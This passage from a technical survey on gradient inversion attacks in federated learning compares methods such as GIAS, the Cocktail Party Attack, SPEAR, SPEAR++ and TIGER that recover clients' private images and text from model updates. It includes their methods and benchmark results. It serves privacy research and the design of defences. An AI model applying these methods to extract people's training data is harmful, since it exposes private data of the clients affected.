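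The second replacement normalised the dummy batch with its own statistics and used the averages only in a penalty, as GradInversion does. The CIFAR-10 images were much better than with the first replacement but lacked some detail, and the ImageNet picture was unrecognisable. In a separate test on 16 images, quality also dropped when the attacker had to optimise the labels along with the pictures.

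Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield (2026), in *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser*, retested GradInversion on clients that trained on five batches before sending an update. It reached only 8.70 dB on CIFAR-10. However, they ran it for about 500 iterations with five starts, while the original used 20,000 iterations and eight starts, so the low score is weak evidence of which assumption failed.

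*CENSOR* (2025) tests GradInversion and three generator-based attacks on single images over the first five epochs of training. It concludes that the threat lies mostly in the first few epochs, which is hard to reconcile with GradInversion's results on a fully trained network.

Many models have no batch normalisation statistics for an attacker to use. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* points out that federated models may leave out batch normalisation for privacy or because it doesn't suit the task.

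### Searching inside a generator

A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture. Instead of adjusting pixels, the attacker can adjust the code until the generated picture's gradient matches the observed one. DCGAN, one of the generators Jeon and colleagues use, turns a code of 100 numbers into a 32×32 colour picture with 3,072 pixel values. The attacker then has about 31 times fewer unknowns to search over, but can find only pictures the generator can produce.

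Jeon and colleagues prove that the restriction does little harm if the generator can produce an image close enough to the private one. As the generator's error on the private image shrinks to zero, so does the error of the best latent code. The proof assumes that the network's activations are smooth and that no other image has the same gradient as the private one, so it doesn't cover cases where the gradient is ambiguous.

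The latent search quickly found a plausible picture and then stopped improving. Jeon and colleagues added a second stage, which keeps the latent code fixed and adjusts the generator's parameters separately for each image. They call the two-stage attack GIAS. The table gives their results for batches of four ImageNet pictures, reduced to 64×64 pixels, on an untrained ResNet-18. Their generator had been trained on ImageNet.

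| What the attacker adjusts | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 13.78 | 0.254 | 0.438 |
| Latent code | 14.27 | 0.311 | 0.323 |
| Parameters of an untrained generator | 14.70 | 0.352 | 0.512 |
| Latent code, then parameters (GIAS) | 15.58 | 0.390 | 0.302 |
| Pixels, with batch statistics | 15.52 | 0.351 | 0.365 |
| GIAS, with batch statistics | 16.31 | 0.431 | 0.286 |

GIAS raised PSNR about as much as using the batch statistics did, without information about the particular batch. Its average PSNR on batches of 32 was comparable to that of the pixel search on batches of four. The untrained generator also scored higher than the pixel search on PSNR and SSIM, so part of the benefit comes from the generator's architecture rather than its training images.

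Zhang and colleagues built an attack called CI-Net around that effect. It trains a large convolutional generator from scratch on the client's gradient, and the generator's structure favours natural images over noise. On batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images, it reached 31.40 dB, compared with 11.05 dB for GIAS. But Zhang and colleagues had replaced the ReLUs in the client's ResNet-18 with sigmoids, and Guo and colleagues found that CI-Net fails with every other activation function they tried. Guo and colleagues suggest that sigmoids are vulnerable because they are almost linear over the range of values the network produces.

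A pretrained generator also has to suit the client's data. When Jeon and colleagues attacked face images with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, the latent search failed completely. They got around this by using gradients from 200 clients over four rounds to train a face generator without any face pictures, though the server has to wait to collect those gradients. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) lists a match between the generator's training data and the target images as an additional assumption of such attacks.

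### Replacing the gradient with noise

If a generator can produce convincing images of any class, an attack that uses it may produce them without any information from the client's gradient. Guo and colleagues tested this with Generative Gradient Leakage (GGL), an attack that adjusts only the generator's latent code. They gave GGL the correct labels and a generator trained on ImageNet, but replaced the client's gradient with random Gaussian noise. GGL still produced images that were semantically similar to the private ones. When they used real gradients from CIFAR-100, which the generator did not suit, GGL's images were not semantically similar to the private ones.

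The images in the noise test can't have revealed anything about the client's pictures beyond their labels. So if the attacker has the label and a good generator, a picture of the right kind of object isn't evidence of recovery. To show that the gradient contributed, researchers need to compare the result with the same attack's output from noise or from another client's gradient. They also need a measure that distinguishes the private picture from others of its class, such as the nearest-neighbour test for GradInversion.

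Guo and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, but measurements by Baglin and colleagues support the same conclusion. Baglin and colleagues tested several attacks on CIFAR-10 before and after adding a little noise to the client's update. The PSNR of their own attack fell from 20.86 to 17.22 dB, as one would expect if it relied on the update, while GGL's rose slightly from 11.42 to 12.28 dB. However, GGL came closer to the private image when the batch contained only one image, so it may not ignore the gradient entirely.

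The noise test doesn't discredit every attack that uses a generator. GIAS and CI-Net adjust the generator's parameters, which lets them reproduce details that the original generator could not. This also weakens the prior, because the attack is no longer limited to the images the generator learned to produce.

### Denoisers

A denoiser is a network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. An attacker can use one to correct the dummy image during the search without restricting the image to a generator's output. *GUIDE* distinguishes this from attacks in which a diffusion model generates the picture from pure noise while the gradient steers each step.

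Baglin and colleagues use a flow-matching model, which learns to move from noise to a picture along a straight path. At each point on the path, the model predicts a velocity, which is the direction and speed of the movement. They add the squared length of this velocity to the objective because they expect a realistic image to need little correction and a noisy one to need a lot. They found that the velocity shrank as they removed noise from an image.

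The proof that the penalty moves the dummy image towards natural images assumes this relationship, which can't hold exactly. The model is trained to predict a velocity equal to the image minus the starting noise. At the end of the path the noise averages out to zero, so the ideal velocity for a clean image is the image itself. The penalty can therefore also favour images with small pixel values, whether or not they are realistic.

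The test assumed that the server was honest but curious and that clients trained a small convolutional network on five batches before sending an update. Baglin and colleagues compared their attack with Surrogate Model Extension, which handles the local steps the same way but has no flow model.

| Dataset | Attack | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS (AlexNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Surrogate Model Extension | 18.31 | 0.560 | 0.075 |
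| CIFAR-10 | with the flow-matching prior | 20.86 | 0.621 | 0.087 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Surrogate Model Extension | 15.19 | 0.423 | 0.064 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | with the flow-matching prior | 15.50 | 0.444 | 0.050 |

The prior raised PSNR by 2.55 dB on CIFAR-10 but by only 0.31 dB on Tiny-ImageNet, and took almost four times as much computation. Baglin and colleagues trained the flow model on ImageNet and stress that the attacker needs no data from the client's own dataset, which the CIFAR-10 result supports. Tiny-ImageNet is a weaker test because its pictures come from ImageNet and the model may have seen some of them, though the gain there was still small.

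### A generator with positional gradients

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* attacks fine-tuned vision transformers by combining a generator with the gradients of position embeddings that the server adds. The attacker also needs the labels, and the generator must be trained on similar pictures. The clients start from a model pretrained on ImageNet.

On batches of four CIFAR-10 images, the position gradients raised the PSNR of GIAS from 12.10 to 20.97 dB. The attack reached only 13.71 dB at a batch size of 16 and 11.83 dB at 32, and the gains over plain GIAS were smaller. Results on 64×64 face pictures from the CelebA dataset show the same decline:

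| Batch size | GIAS (dB) | With position gradients (dB) | Gain (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.48 | 22.44 | 9.96 |
| 4 | 11.00 | 17.25 | 6.25 |
| 16 | 10.80 | 12.79 | 1.99 |
| 32 | 10.63 | 11.89 | 1.26 |

The labels and the pretrained generator can't explain the large gains on small batches, because both versions use the same ones. The attack still reached 24.16 dB on single CIFAR-100 images with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, so the generator didn't need to match the client's data exactly.

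The starting weights mattered more. On single CIFAR-10 images, PSNR fell from 25.91 to 17.67 dB when the clients started from a model pretrained on CIFAR instead of ImageNet. It fell only to 23.47 dB when one of the two small matrices that the clients fine-tune started at zero, as is usual, instead of both starting at random values.

Encouraging reconstructions from different starts to agree, which had helped GradInversion, made little difference here. A simple version without alignment raised PSNR by about 0.6 dB, with or without the position gradients, but neither gain was statistically significant over 30 reconstructions.

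At a batch size of 32, the remaining advantage on faces is 1.26 dB, and SSIM rises only from 0.178 to 0.190. A generator trained on faces can produce a generic face without any information from the client, so a score of 11.89 dB would have to be compared with the score from random gradients before it could count as recovery of a particular person.

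## Can algebra separate a batch where optimisation fails?

In the face experiment, a generator and position gradients together gave little advantage once the batch reached 32 images. Some attacks handle much larger batches by working from the gradient of a fully connected layer, where the examples mix linearly, and trying to undo the mixing instead of searching over pixels. If such an attack recovers a batch that gradient matching can't, the update held enough information and gradient matching failed because of its search.

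### What one layer reveals about a batch

Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each input in the batch. Let $E$ have one row for each unit in the layer and one column for each example, containing the error signals divided by B. The layer's weight gradient is then

$$G = EX$$

Every row of $G$ is a weighted sum of the same B inputs, so the rank of $G$ is at most B even if the layer has thousands of units. If the inputs are linearly independent and so are the columns of $E$, the rank is exactly B. The attacker can then get the batch size from the rank, and knows that every private input is a weighted sum of the rows of $G$.

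The gradient doesn't show which weighted sums are the inputs. For any invertible B×B matrix $M$,

$$G = (EM^{-1})(MX)$$

so the mixed inputs $MX$ fit this layer's weight gradient as well as the real ones do.

In the batch from the first section, the inputs were (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.4, 0.0), and one unit had error signals −0.4 and −0.1. If we replace the first input with the midpoint of the two, (0.45, 0.65, 0.25), and change the signals to −0.8 and 0.3, the averaged weight gradient is still (−0.075, −0.2, −0.1) and the bias gradient is still −0.25. The same substitution works for every unit in the layer. We could usually detect it from the rest of the network, because the midpoint would produce different error signals from the ones we made up.

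The bias gradient rules out some mixtures. If we replaced the first input with the sum of the two instead of the midpoint, we could still match the weight gradient, but the bias gradient would change to −0.05. Only mixtures whose coefficients add up to one can match both gradients.

The attacker therefore has to find B² numbers, or B(B − 1) with the bias gradient, whatever the size of the images. A batch of 20 colour pictures at 720×720 has 31 million pixel values, but with the bias gradient the attacker needs to find only 380 numbers to recover it exactly. This holds only if the layer has at least B units. With fewer, the rows of $G$ can't span all the inputs, and this layer alone doesn't determine the batch.

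### Separating images like voices

Signal processing has long studied how to recover several signals from several mixtures of them. In the standard example, a few microphones at a party each record everyone talking at once, and the task is to isolate each voice. *Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2023) treats the rows of the gradient as the recordings and the private inputs as the voices.

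Their attack uses independent component analysis, which works because the values in a mixture of unrelated signals usually follow a bell curve more closely than the values in each signal do. The attacker searches for a B×B matrix that turns the gradient rows into outputs whose values are as far from a bell curve as possible. One penalty keeps the rows of this matrix different from one another, and a total variation penalty favours smooth images. The method can return either an image or its negative, so the attacker picks between them by eye.

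The bell-curve term contributed least. In a test on 32 images, removing it worsened LPIPS from 0.081 to 0.092, while removing total variation worsened LPIPS to 0.368. Removing the penalty for similar rows, which is meant to keep the outputs independent of one another, worsened it to 0.546 because the attack kept finding the same image.

Kariyappa and colleagues compared the attack with cosine matching on a two-layer network with 256 hidden units. For 64 pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, LPIPS was 0.217 for their attack and 0.620 for cosine matching. For 256 pictures, equal to the number of hidden units, the scores were 0.388 and 0.720. The advantage was smaller on the 32×32 pictures of CIFAR-10 and almost vanished at a batch size of 256 (0.610 against 0.614). Larger pictures probably help because each pixel is another sample of the same mixture, while the number of unknowns stays at B².

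The attack also works on FedAvg updates, because the weight change after several local steps is still a weighted sum of the client's inputs. When a client made ten passes over 64 Tiny-ImageNet images, the reconstructions had an LPIPS of 0.213, about the same as for a single gradient.

For a convolutional network, the attack separates the features that enter the first fully connected layer. The attacker then searches for an image that produces each set of features. On VGG-16 with ImageNet pictures, the reconstructions had an LPIPS of 0.483 for a batch of 32 and 0.509 for a batch of 1,024. With cosine matching, LPIPS rose from 0.536 for a batch of 32 to 0.652 for a batch of 256, and larger batches ran out of memory on a machine with eight GPUs.

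Increasing the batch size 32-fold therefore made little difference to the separation, although an LPIPS of about 0.5 still indicates a poor reconstruction. Most of the recovered features were nearly identical to the real ones, so much of the remaining error must come from turning features back into images. Kariyappa and colleagues argued in the paper's 2022 preprint that the difficulty of large batches is a limitation of existing attacks, not a privacy property of federated learning. Their results support this for batches no larger than the layer they attack.

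### Using the zeros from ReLU

A ReLU unit that is off for an example passes back an error signal of exactly zero. In an untrained network, about half the units are off for any example, so about half the entries of $E$ are zero. Mixing the examples' signals destroys this pattern, because a sum of two signals is normally zero only where both are zero. The attacker can therefore recognise the right separation by its many zeros.

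*SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) uses this to recover whole batches exactly. The attack first factorises the gradient into any two matrices of rank B, which gives the real $E$ except for an unknown mixing of its columns. It then picks B − 1 units at random. If all of them are off for one example, that example's error signals there are zero. This gives B − 1 equations for the example's B unknown mixing coefficients, enough to determine its signals at every other unit, apart from a common scale.

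The attacker can check whether a draw was lucky by counting the zeros in the column it produces. About half of the entries are zero after a lucky draw, and far fewer after an unlucky one. In a layer of 400 units, for instance, *SPEAR* keeps a column only if at least 39.5% of its entries are zero. Once the attack has enough columns, it uses the bias gradient to find their scales and solves linear equations to recover the inputs. Finally, it checks that the recovered inputs switch on exactly those units whose error signals aren't zero.

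The attack needs no labels or assumptions about what images look like. The table gives results for batches of 20 ImageNet images at 256×256 on a fully connected network. CI-Net is the attack from the previous section that trains a generator on the client's gradient.

| Attack | PSNR (dB) | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|
| CI-Net, network with ReLUs | 15.6 | 1.6 hours |
| CI-Net, network with sigmoids | 38.0 | 1.6 hours |
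| Geiping and colleagues | 19.6 | 18 minutes |
| *SPEAR* | 124.2 | 2 minutes |

At 124 dB, the typical pixel is off by less than a millionth of its range, which is just numerical error. Larger images did not change the quality, and with batches of 20, *SPEAR* recovered 99 of 100 batches at 720×720, the same as at 32×32. Dimitrov and colleagues report exact recovery of up to about 25 images in around a minute, although their detailed results for batches of 20 range from 1.4 to 2.6 minutes.

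The running time is what stops the attack at about 25 images. Each of the B − 1 chosen units is off for a particular example with a probability of about one half, and any of the B examples will do. The chance that a draw is useful is therefore roughly

$$\frac{B}{2^{B-1}}$$

The chance that a single draw finds an example is about 2% for a batch of 10, 0.004% for 20 and 0.00015% for 25. The attack has to find every example, and the expected number of draws this takes roughly doubles with each added image, from about 180,000 for a batch of 16 to more than $10^{30}$ for a batch of 100.

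On a network with 200 units per layer, the attack's success rate fell from 99% at a batch size of 20 to 63% at 24. Dimitrov and colleagues attribute the drop to batches that needed more than the two billion draws they allowed. In a layer of this width, each example leaves about 100 units off, and the method needs only 23 of them, so the data was almost certainly still recoverable from the gradient. On networks with 2,000 units, the attack needed about a twentieth as many draws and recovered every batch.

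Gradient matching can reduce the number of draws, because a rough reconstruction shows which units are probably off for each image and the attacker can draw from those instead of the whole layer. In a small test on ten batches of 50 Tiny-ImageNet pictures, cosine matching alone reached 26.5 dB, and the combined attack recovered every batch exactly. With batches of 100 and a wider network, it recovered six of the ten batches, and in the other four it still found more than 97 of the 100 columns. A blurry reconstruction that looks like a partial failure can therefore be enough to recover the whole batch.

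*SPEAR* can also attack later layers, though this takes longer if the network is untrained. For the fifth layer of an untrained six-layer network, each batch took 70 minutes and 17 of 100 batches timed out. The biases dominated that layer's outputs, so its inputs had little influence on which units were on. After 5,000 training steps, each batch took under a minute and the success rate rose above 95%. Training therefore made this attack easier, although it often makes gradient matching harder.

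On VGG-16, *SPEAR* recovered features for batches of 16 with a cosine similarity of 0.984 to the originals, compared with 0.939 for the Cocktail Party Attack. Even when algebra separates the batch almost perfectly, an attacker still has to invert the convolutional layers by optimisation to turn the features into images. The final images improved much less than the features, with LPIPS falling from 0.388 to 0.362.

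### Replacing the random draws

*SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) keeps the factorisation and the final checks but replaces the random draws with a guided search. The attacker takes a candidate set of B mixing coefficients, computes the column of error signals they would produce and adds up the absolute values of those signals. If the length of the coefficient vector is fixed, this sum tends to be lowest when many of the signals are zero, so the attacker can follow its slope down towards a sparse column. The technique comes from dictionary learning, which tries to write each data point as a combination of a few elements.

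The new attack is therefore also an optimisation, but each run adjusts only B numbers instead of every pixel in the batch. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 batches recovered with an average PSNR above 90 dB. Each attack had a million random starts. One optimiser is a version of Adam that keeps the length fixed. The other is projected gradient descent, which takes ordinary steps and then restores the length.

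| Units per layer | Batch size | Adam (%) | Projected descent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95 | 25 |
| 200 | 25 | 77 | 0 |
| 200 | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7 | 77 |

The attack by Bakarsky and colleagues recovered batches of up to 210 images, about eight times as many as *SPEAR* managed without help from gradient matching. They conclude that the running time is now polynomial in the batch size, but their experiments are only weak evidence for this, because every attack had the same number of starts and the success rate eventually dropped. The experiments also show that wider layers allow larger batches, though the limit grows more slowly than the width.

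Some of the failures in the table clearly come from the search. At 210 images, changing only the optimiser raised the success rate from 7% to 77%. With 1,000 units and 150 images, neither optimiser recovered any batch, although each example leaves about 500 units off and only 149 are needed. If the zeros are as random as the analysis in *SPEAR* assumes, an exhaustive search would almost certainly succeed in that case. Bakarsky and colleagues blame false minima, which become more common as the batch grows relative to the layer.

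Longer local training didn't stop the attack, which recovered 92% of 150-image datasets from FedAvg updates after 75 local steps, judged by a looser threshold of 25 dB. With noise about as large as a typical gradient entry, 75% of 20-image batches still passed that threshold.

Both attacks need a fully connected layer with ReLU units. With leaky ReLUs there are no zeros to find.

### Adding the subspace to gradient matching

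In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas keep gradient matching and use algebra only to narrow the search. They use the first layer's gradient to calculate the space spanned by the inputs. The hard version searches only within that space. The soft version still adjusts every pixel but penalises dummy inputs for leaving the space. Both versions also penalise the activations in later fully connected layers for leaving the spaces calculated from those layers' gradients.

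The linear constraint allows any mixture of the inputs, while the affine constraint allows only mixtures whose coefficients add up to one. For 16 CIFAR-10 images, the hard version reduces the unknowns from 49,152 pixel values to 256 coefficients with the linear constraint and 240 with the affine one.

The table gives LPIPS on CIFAR-10 for a three-layer ReLU network with 512 units per hidden layer. Each figure is an average over five batches, and the attacker knew the batch size but not the labels.

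| Attack | 16 images | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine matching | 0.206 | 0.350 | 0.482 | 0.565 | 0.597 |
| Cocktail Party Attack | 0.162 | 0.205 | 0.286 | 0.517 | 0.577 |
| Soft linear | 0.077 | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.504 | 0.580 |
| Hard linear | 0.135 | 0.277 | 0.450 | 0.544 | 0.587 |
| Soft affine | 0.161 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.474 | 0.587 |
| Hard affine | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.307 | 0.484 | 0.587 |

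The best constrained attack beats both baselines for batches of up to 128 images, but at 256 every method does badly. At 64 images, the soft affine version does much better than the hard affine one despite having about 49 times as many unknowns, so a smaller search space is not always easier to search.

On Tiny-ImageNet the results depended on the activation function. With leaky ReLUs and 128 images, the soft affine attack reached 0.092, against 0.274 for the Cocktail Party Attack and 0.406 for cosine matching. With ordinary ReLUs, the Cocktail Party Attack did better than the soft affine attack at every batch size of 32 or more. At most ten units in the second layer were active, too few to reveal the space spanned by a batch of 32.

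On VGG-16, which attack did better depended on whether the attacker knew the labels. For 256 ImageNet pictures, the hard linear attack recovered features with a cosine similarity of 0.614 without labels and 0.957 with them. The Cocktail Party Attack doesn't use labels, so it scored 0.919 in both cases.

As with cosine matching, overestimating the batch size often helped the constrained attacks, while underestimating it hurt every method. When the soft affine attack assumed 32 images for a batch of 16, the LPIPS of the 16 best reconstructions improved from 0.161 to 0.034. Bouros and Liavas explain that the constrained attacks tend to find some images twice, and extra dummy images make them more likely to find the rest. With 128 images, where the search already performed poorly, assuming 160 made the soft affine result slightly worse.

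They also clipped the gradients of batches of 32 and added random noise. On the three-layer network, some images remained recognisable until the noise was about as strong as the gradient. On VGG-16, some remained recognisable even when the noise had around 30 times the gradient's power. This is probably because the gradient has low rank. Noise spreads over thousands of directions in a large layer, while the signal from 32 images lies in only 32 of them. The constrained attacks generally tolerated noise better than the Cocktail Party Attack, and the linear and affine versions performed about equally well.

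### A theorem for wide random networks

These attacks all separate the batch by using an extra property of the inputs, the activations or the rest of the gradient. Wang and colleagues prove that, in some networks, one gradient determines the whole batch without any assumption about what images look like.

They start with a two-layer network with $m$ hidden units, random Gaussian weights $w_j$ in the first layer and a weight of $1/m$ on every unit in the second. For the squared error, and leaving out constant factors, the gradient of the weight on unit $j$ is

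$$g_j = \sum_{i=1}^{B} r_i\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x_i)$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function and $r_i$ is the prediction error on example $i$. Each hidden unit therefore measures the same batch from a different random direction. By averaging these measurements with suitable weights, the attacker can estimate

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{B} \lambda_i\, x_i \otimes x_i \otimes x_i$$

a three-dimensional table that contains a weighted sum of the products of every three input values. (For ReLU networks the attacker has to start from products of four values.)

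Products of two values wouldn't be enough, because rotating the equilateral triangle formed by the three inputs in the earlier example leaves the averages of $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$ unchanged. The average of $x_1^3$ does change as the triangle turns. If the inputs are linearly independent, there is only one way to split $T$ into $B$ such terms, apart from their order. The gradient then determines the batch, and a tensor decomposition algorithm can find it in time proportional to $Bmd$ for inputs with $d$ values.

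The guarantee depends on several conditions. The inputs must have length one and be linearly independent, and the activation function can't be linear or quadratic. Leaving out constants, logarithms and powers of B, the batch size can be at most about $d^{1/4}$ and the width and error must satisfy

$$m \gtrsim \frac{d}{\pi^4}, \qquad \text{error} \lesssim \frac{1}{\pi^2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

where $\pi$ is the smallest singular value of the batch, which measures how distinct the inputs are.

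These conditions are restrictive for images. Ignoring the hidden factors, $d^{1/4}$ is about 7 for CIFAR-10 images and 20 for 224×224 ImageNet images. If two inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.99, $\pi$ is at most 0.1, so the required width is at least 10,000 times the width needed for perpendicular inputs. The synthetic experiments used 5,000 hidden units and only two inputs, which were perpendicular.

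For deeper networks, the main version of the algorithm lets the server choose weights that carry the input unchanged to the last layers, which an honest-but-curious server can't do. Wang and colleagues also sketch a passive version for random weights. It requires every layer to preserve all the information about its input, so ReLU layers must have a width several times $d$.

The theorem therefore shows that averaging doesn't always hide individual examples, but it doesn't cover trained networks, convolutional layers or batches of hundreds of images. The limits on width and batch size are specific to this algorithm, and a better one might loosen them. *SPEAR* already recovers 20 CIFAR-10 images from layers with 200 units, far narrower than the inputs.

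### Checking words against the gradient

Text is awkward for gradient matching because it consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The attacker can adjust a token's embedding continuously, but the result may not be close to any real token. But the fixed vocabulary also helps the attacker, who can test every possible token instead of optimising an embedding.

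In a transformer, the gradient of the weights that compute attention queries has the same product structure as a fully connected layer's gradient. Its rank is at most the total number of tokens in the batch. If this number is smaller than the dimension of the model's internal vectors, the gradient reveals the space spanned by the tokens' vectors. Longer texts therefore count towards this limit just as larger batches do.

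DAGER, an attack from 2024, checks whether each candidate token's vector lies in this space. A wrong token's vector is unlikely to lie there. In a decoder, the type of transformer that generates text, each position depends only on the tokens before it, so the attacker can rebuild a sequence from left to right, testing one position at a time.

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance. The attack adjusts the embeddings until the vectors at up to 15 layers lie close to the spaces revealed by the gradients, then picks the nearest real tokens. The paper tests both attacks on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a decoder, with 16-token sequences. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how much the recovered tokens overlap with the original ones, regardless of order.

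| Batch size | DAGER, exact gradient | TIGER, exact gradient | DAGER, slight noise | TIGER, slight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 0 | 97.4 |
| 2 | 92.2 | 98.9 | 0 | 89.8 |
| 4 | 90.6 | 99.1 | 0 | 92.9 |
| 8 | 85.8 | 92.2 | 0 | 83.9 |

Noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ pushed even the correct tokens outside DAGER's tolerance, so the attack rejected everything. Rounding the gradients to a common 16-bit format also reduced DAGER's score to zero, but TIGER still scored 94.5 on batches of four. With ten times as much noise, TIGER's score on batches of eight fell to 27.8.

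Encoders, which are often used to classify text, are harder to attack because every position depends on all the others. Even if an attacker knew every token in two 16-token sequences, there would be about $10^{35}$ ways to arrange them. On the encoder EmbeddingGemma-300M, TIGER scored 90.8 for a single sequence and 60.3 for a batch of 16. LAMP, an earlier attack that combines gradient matching with a language model, scored 9.8 and 23.3.

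LAMP's score probably rose with the batch size because common words match by chance more often when there is more text. A score of about 20 on a large batch is therefore weak evidence that the attack recovered the text. With slight noise, TIGER scored 22.3 on batches of 16, just below LAMP's 22.9.

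## When an attack fails, is the information missing or did the search fail?

Algebraic attacks recover whole batches from gradients that pixel optimisation can't invert, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the data was safe. Wang and colleagues say an attack can fail because the gradient doesn't determine the input, or because it does but the optimiser can't find the input in a reasonable time. They observe that in most earlier papers, researchers assumed the information was missing and concluded that attackers need priors.

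Why an attack failed matters to anyone who relies on that failure to protect data. No later attack can extract information that is missing from the update, but if the search failed, a server that stored the update can try again with a better method.

Liu and colleagues note that defences raise the same problem, because a defence can defeat one attack without hiding the data. Using their theory for two-layer networks with random weights, they can distinguish these cases for some defences. Gradient clipping, which shortens long gradients to a maximum length, doesn't change the error guarantee of their algebraic attack, so clipping alone offers no protection in this setting. For gradient pruning, which sets small entries to zero, they proved a lower limit on the error but couldn't prove an error guarantee for any attack, so they can't say whether the data is recoverable.

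### What the final loss reveals

The true input reproduces the client's gradient, so its matching loss is zero apart from rounding. If an attack ends with a loss near zero but the wrong image, another input matches almost as well, which suggests that the gradient does not single out the true input. If it ends with a much higher loss, the search failed, because the true input would have matched better.

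Models with one weight can show both cases. In the earlier example, the search reached a loss of zero at −0.5 instead of 0.5, so the search worked but the gradient was ambiguous. If the gradient is instead $x^3 - 3x$ and the private input is 3, the server receives 18, which no other real input produces. A search that starts below 1 and takes small steps still ends at −1, where the gradient is 2 and the squared distance is 256. Every small move away from −1 makes the match worse, so the search fails even though the gradient identifies the input.

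In real networks, what counts as a low loss depends on the model. On YOLOv8-nano, the object detector that needed double precision, random noise and the true image give almost the same loss. The comparison should also use the client's normalisation and leave out total variation, which penalises even the true image.

The attack in *GIFD* (2023) searches the intermediate layers of an image generator and keeps the result with the lowest matching loss. The paper notes that a lower loss doesn't always mean a better image, but this rule still worked better than always using the same layer.

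A high final loss proves that the search failed, but the gradient may also be ambiguous. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* describes both obstacles in fine-tuned transformers. The client sends gradients for only a small share of the parameters, and the equations these gradients provide are nonlinear and often ill-conditioned.

Restarts can also show that a search failed. If two runs on the same update end with different losses, the run with the higher loss missed a better match. But many restarts don't guarantee a thorough search. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas found that projecting random images onto the space spanned by a small batch put them all in nearly the same place, so they had to use a special sampling method to spread out the starting points.

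### When less of the gradient gives a better picture

In *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2025) give unusually direct evidence of a failed search. They attacked GoogleNet and Inception-v3, two image classifiers whose blocks apply filters of several sizes in parallel, then repeated the attack using the gradient of only one block.

| Network | Gradient used | Share of parameters | LPIPS |
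|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | all | 100% | 0.205 |
| GoogleNet | first block | 2.27% | 0.088 |
| GoogleNet | fourth block | 9.25% | 0.076 |
| Inception-v3 | all | 100% | 0.267 |
| Inception-v3 | first block | 1.14% | 0.086 |
| Inception-v3 | fourth block | 5.26% | 0.080 |

The attack did worse with the full gradient, even though the full gradient includes the gradient of each block and so can't contain less information. Missing information therefore can't explain the worse result. Du and colleagues suggest that matching the full gradient takes too much computation.

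Extra equations can rule out wrong answers but also make the right one harder to find. Wang and colleagues expected this difficulty, noting that nonconvex problems are in theory easier to solve when they have more adjustable values than equations. This may also be why some attacks improved when they optimised more dummy images than the batch contained.

The distance used to compare gradients also affects what an attack recovers. *Foreseeing Reconstruction Quality of Gradient Inversion* (Hong, Cho and colleagues, 2024) compares two images and finds that the squared distance recovers the first more accurately than the second, while the cosine distance does the reverse. The clients' gradients are the same in both cases, and the cosine distance ignores only their length, so which image leaks more must depend partly on the search.

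### Walking from noise to the true image

Valadi and colleagues developed a test that costs less than an attack and is meant to help distinguish the two causes. It follows a straight path from a random noise image $x_0$ to the client's image $x^*$:

$$x(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x_0 + \alpha\,x^*$$

The path starts at noise when α is 0 and reaches the true image when α is 1. A falling loss along the path means little by itself, since the loss may fall simply because the noise disappears. So at every fifth point, the test compares the next step towards the true image with ten random steps of the same length and records whether any random step lowers the loss more.

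Valadi and colleagues repeat this from ten noise images. The non-specificity rate, ν, is the share of comparisons in which at least one random step beats the step towards the true image, averaged over α from 0 to 0.9. A rate near 0 means that the step towards the true image is nearly always the best. If it were no better than a random step, it would be the best of the eleven about once in eleven tries, and ν would be about 0.91.

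The random steps are smooth patterns, made by enlarging noise from a quarter of the image's resolution. They are a stronger baseline than pixel noise, which is nearly orthogonal to any useful direction. The test uses only the matching loss, because including total variation would favour steps that remove noise. It calculates the cosine distance in double precision.

The test takes about 4,000 ordinary forward and backward passes. Valadi and colleagues estimate that this is about a tenth of the compute for one attack run, which takes around 10,000 iterations. If each iteration's double backward pass counts as a little over two ordinary passes, the attack needs closer to six times as much compute as the test, or sixty times if it includes a settings search. An attacker can't run the test, because it needs the true image.

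The table compares ν with the results of full attacks on single images. Valadi and colleagues tested the three object detectors on photographs from the COCO dataset. They adapted the other five networks, all image classifiers, to the small pictures of CIFAR-10 by making the first layers shrink the image less.

| Network | Mode | ν | Result of the attack from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | training | 0.97 | failed |
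| YOLOv8-nano | inference | 0.00 | faint structure |
| RetinaNet | training | 0.88 | failed |
| RetinaNet | inference | 0.68 | failed |
| DETR | both the same | 0.91 | failed |
| Swin-T | training | 0.00 | accurate |
| SwinV2-T | training | 0.05 | accurate |
| ConvNeXt-T | training | 0.01 | failed |
| ViT-B/16 | training | 0.09 | failed |
| MaxViT-T | training | 0.76 | failed |

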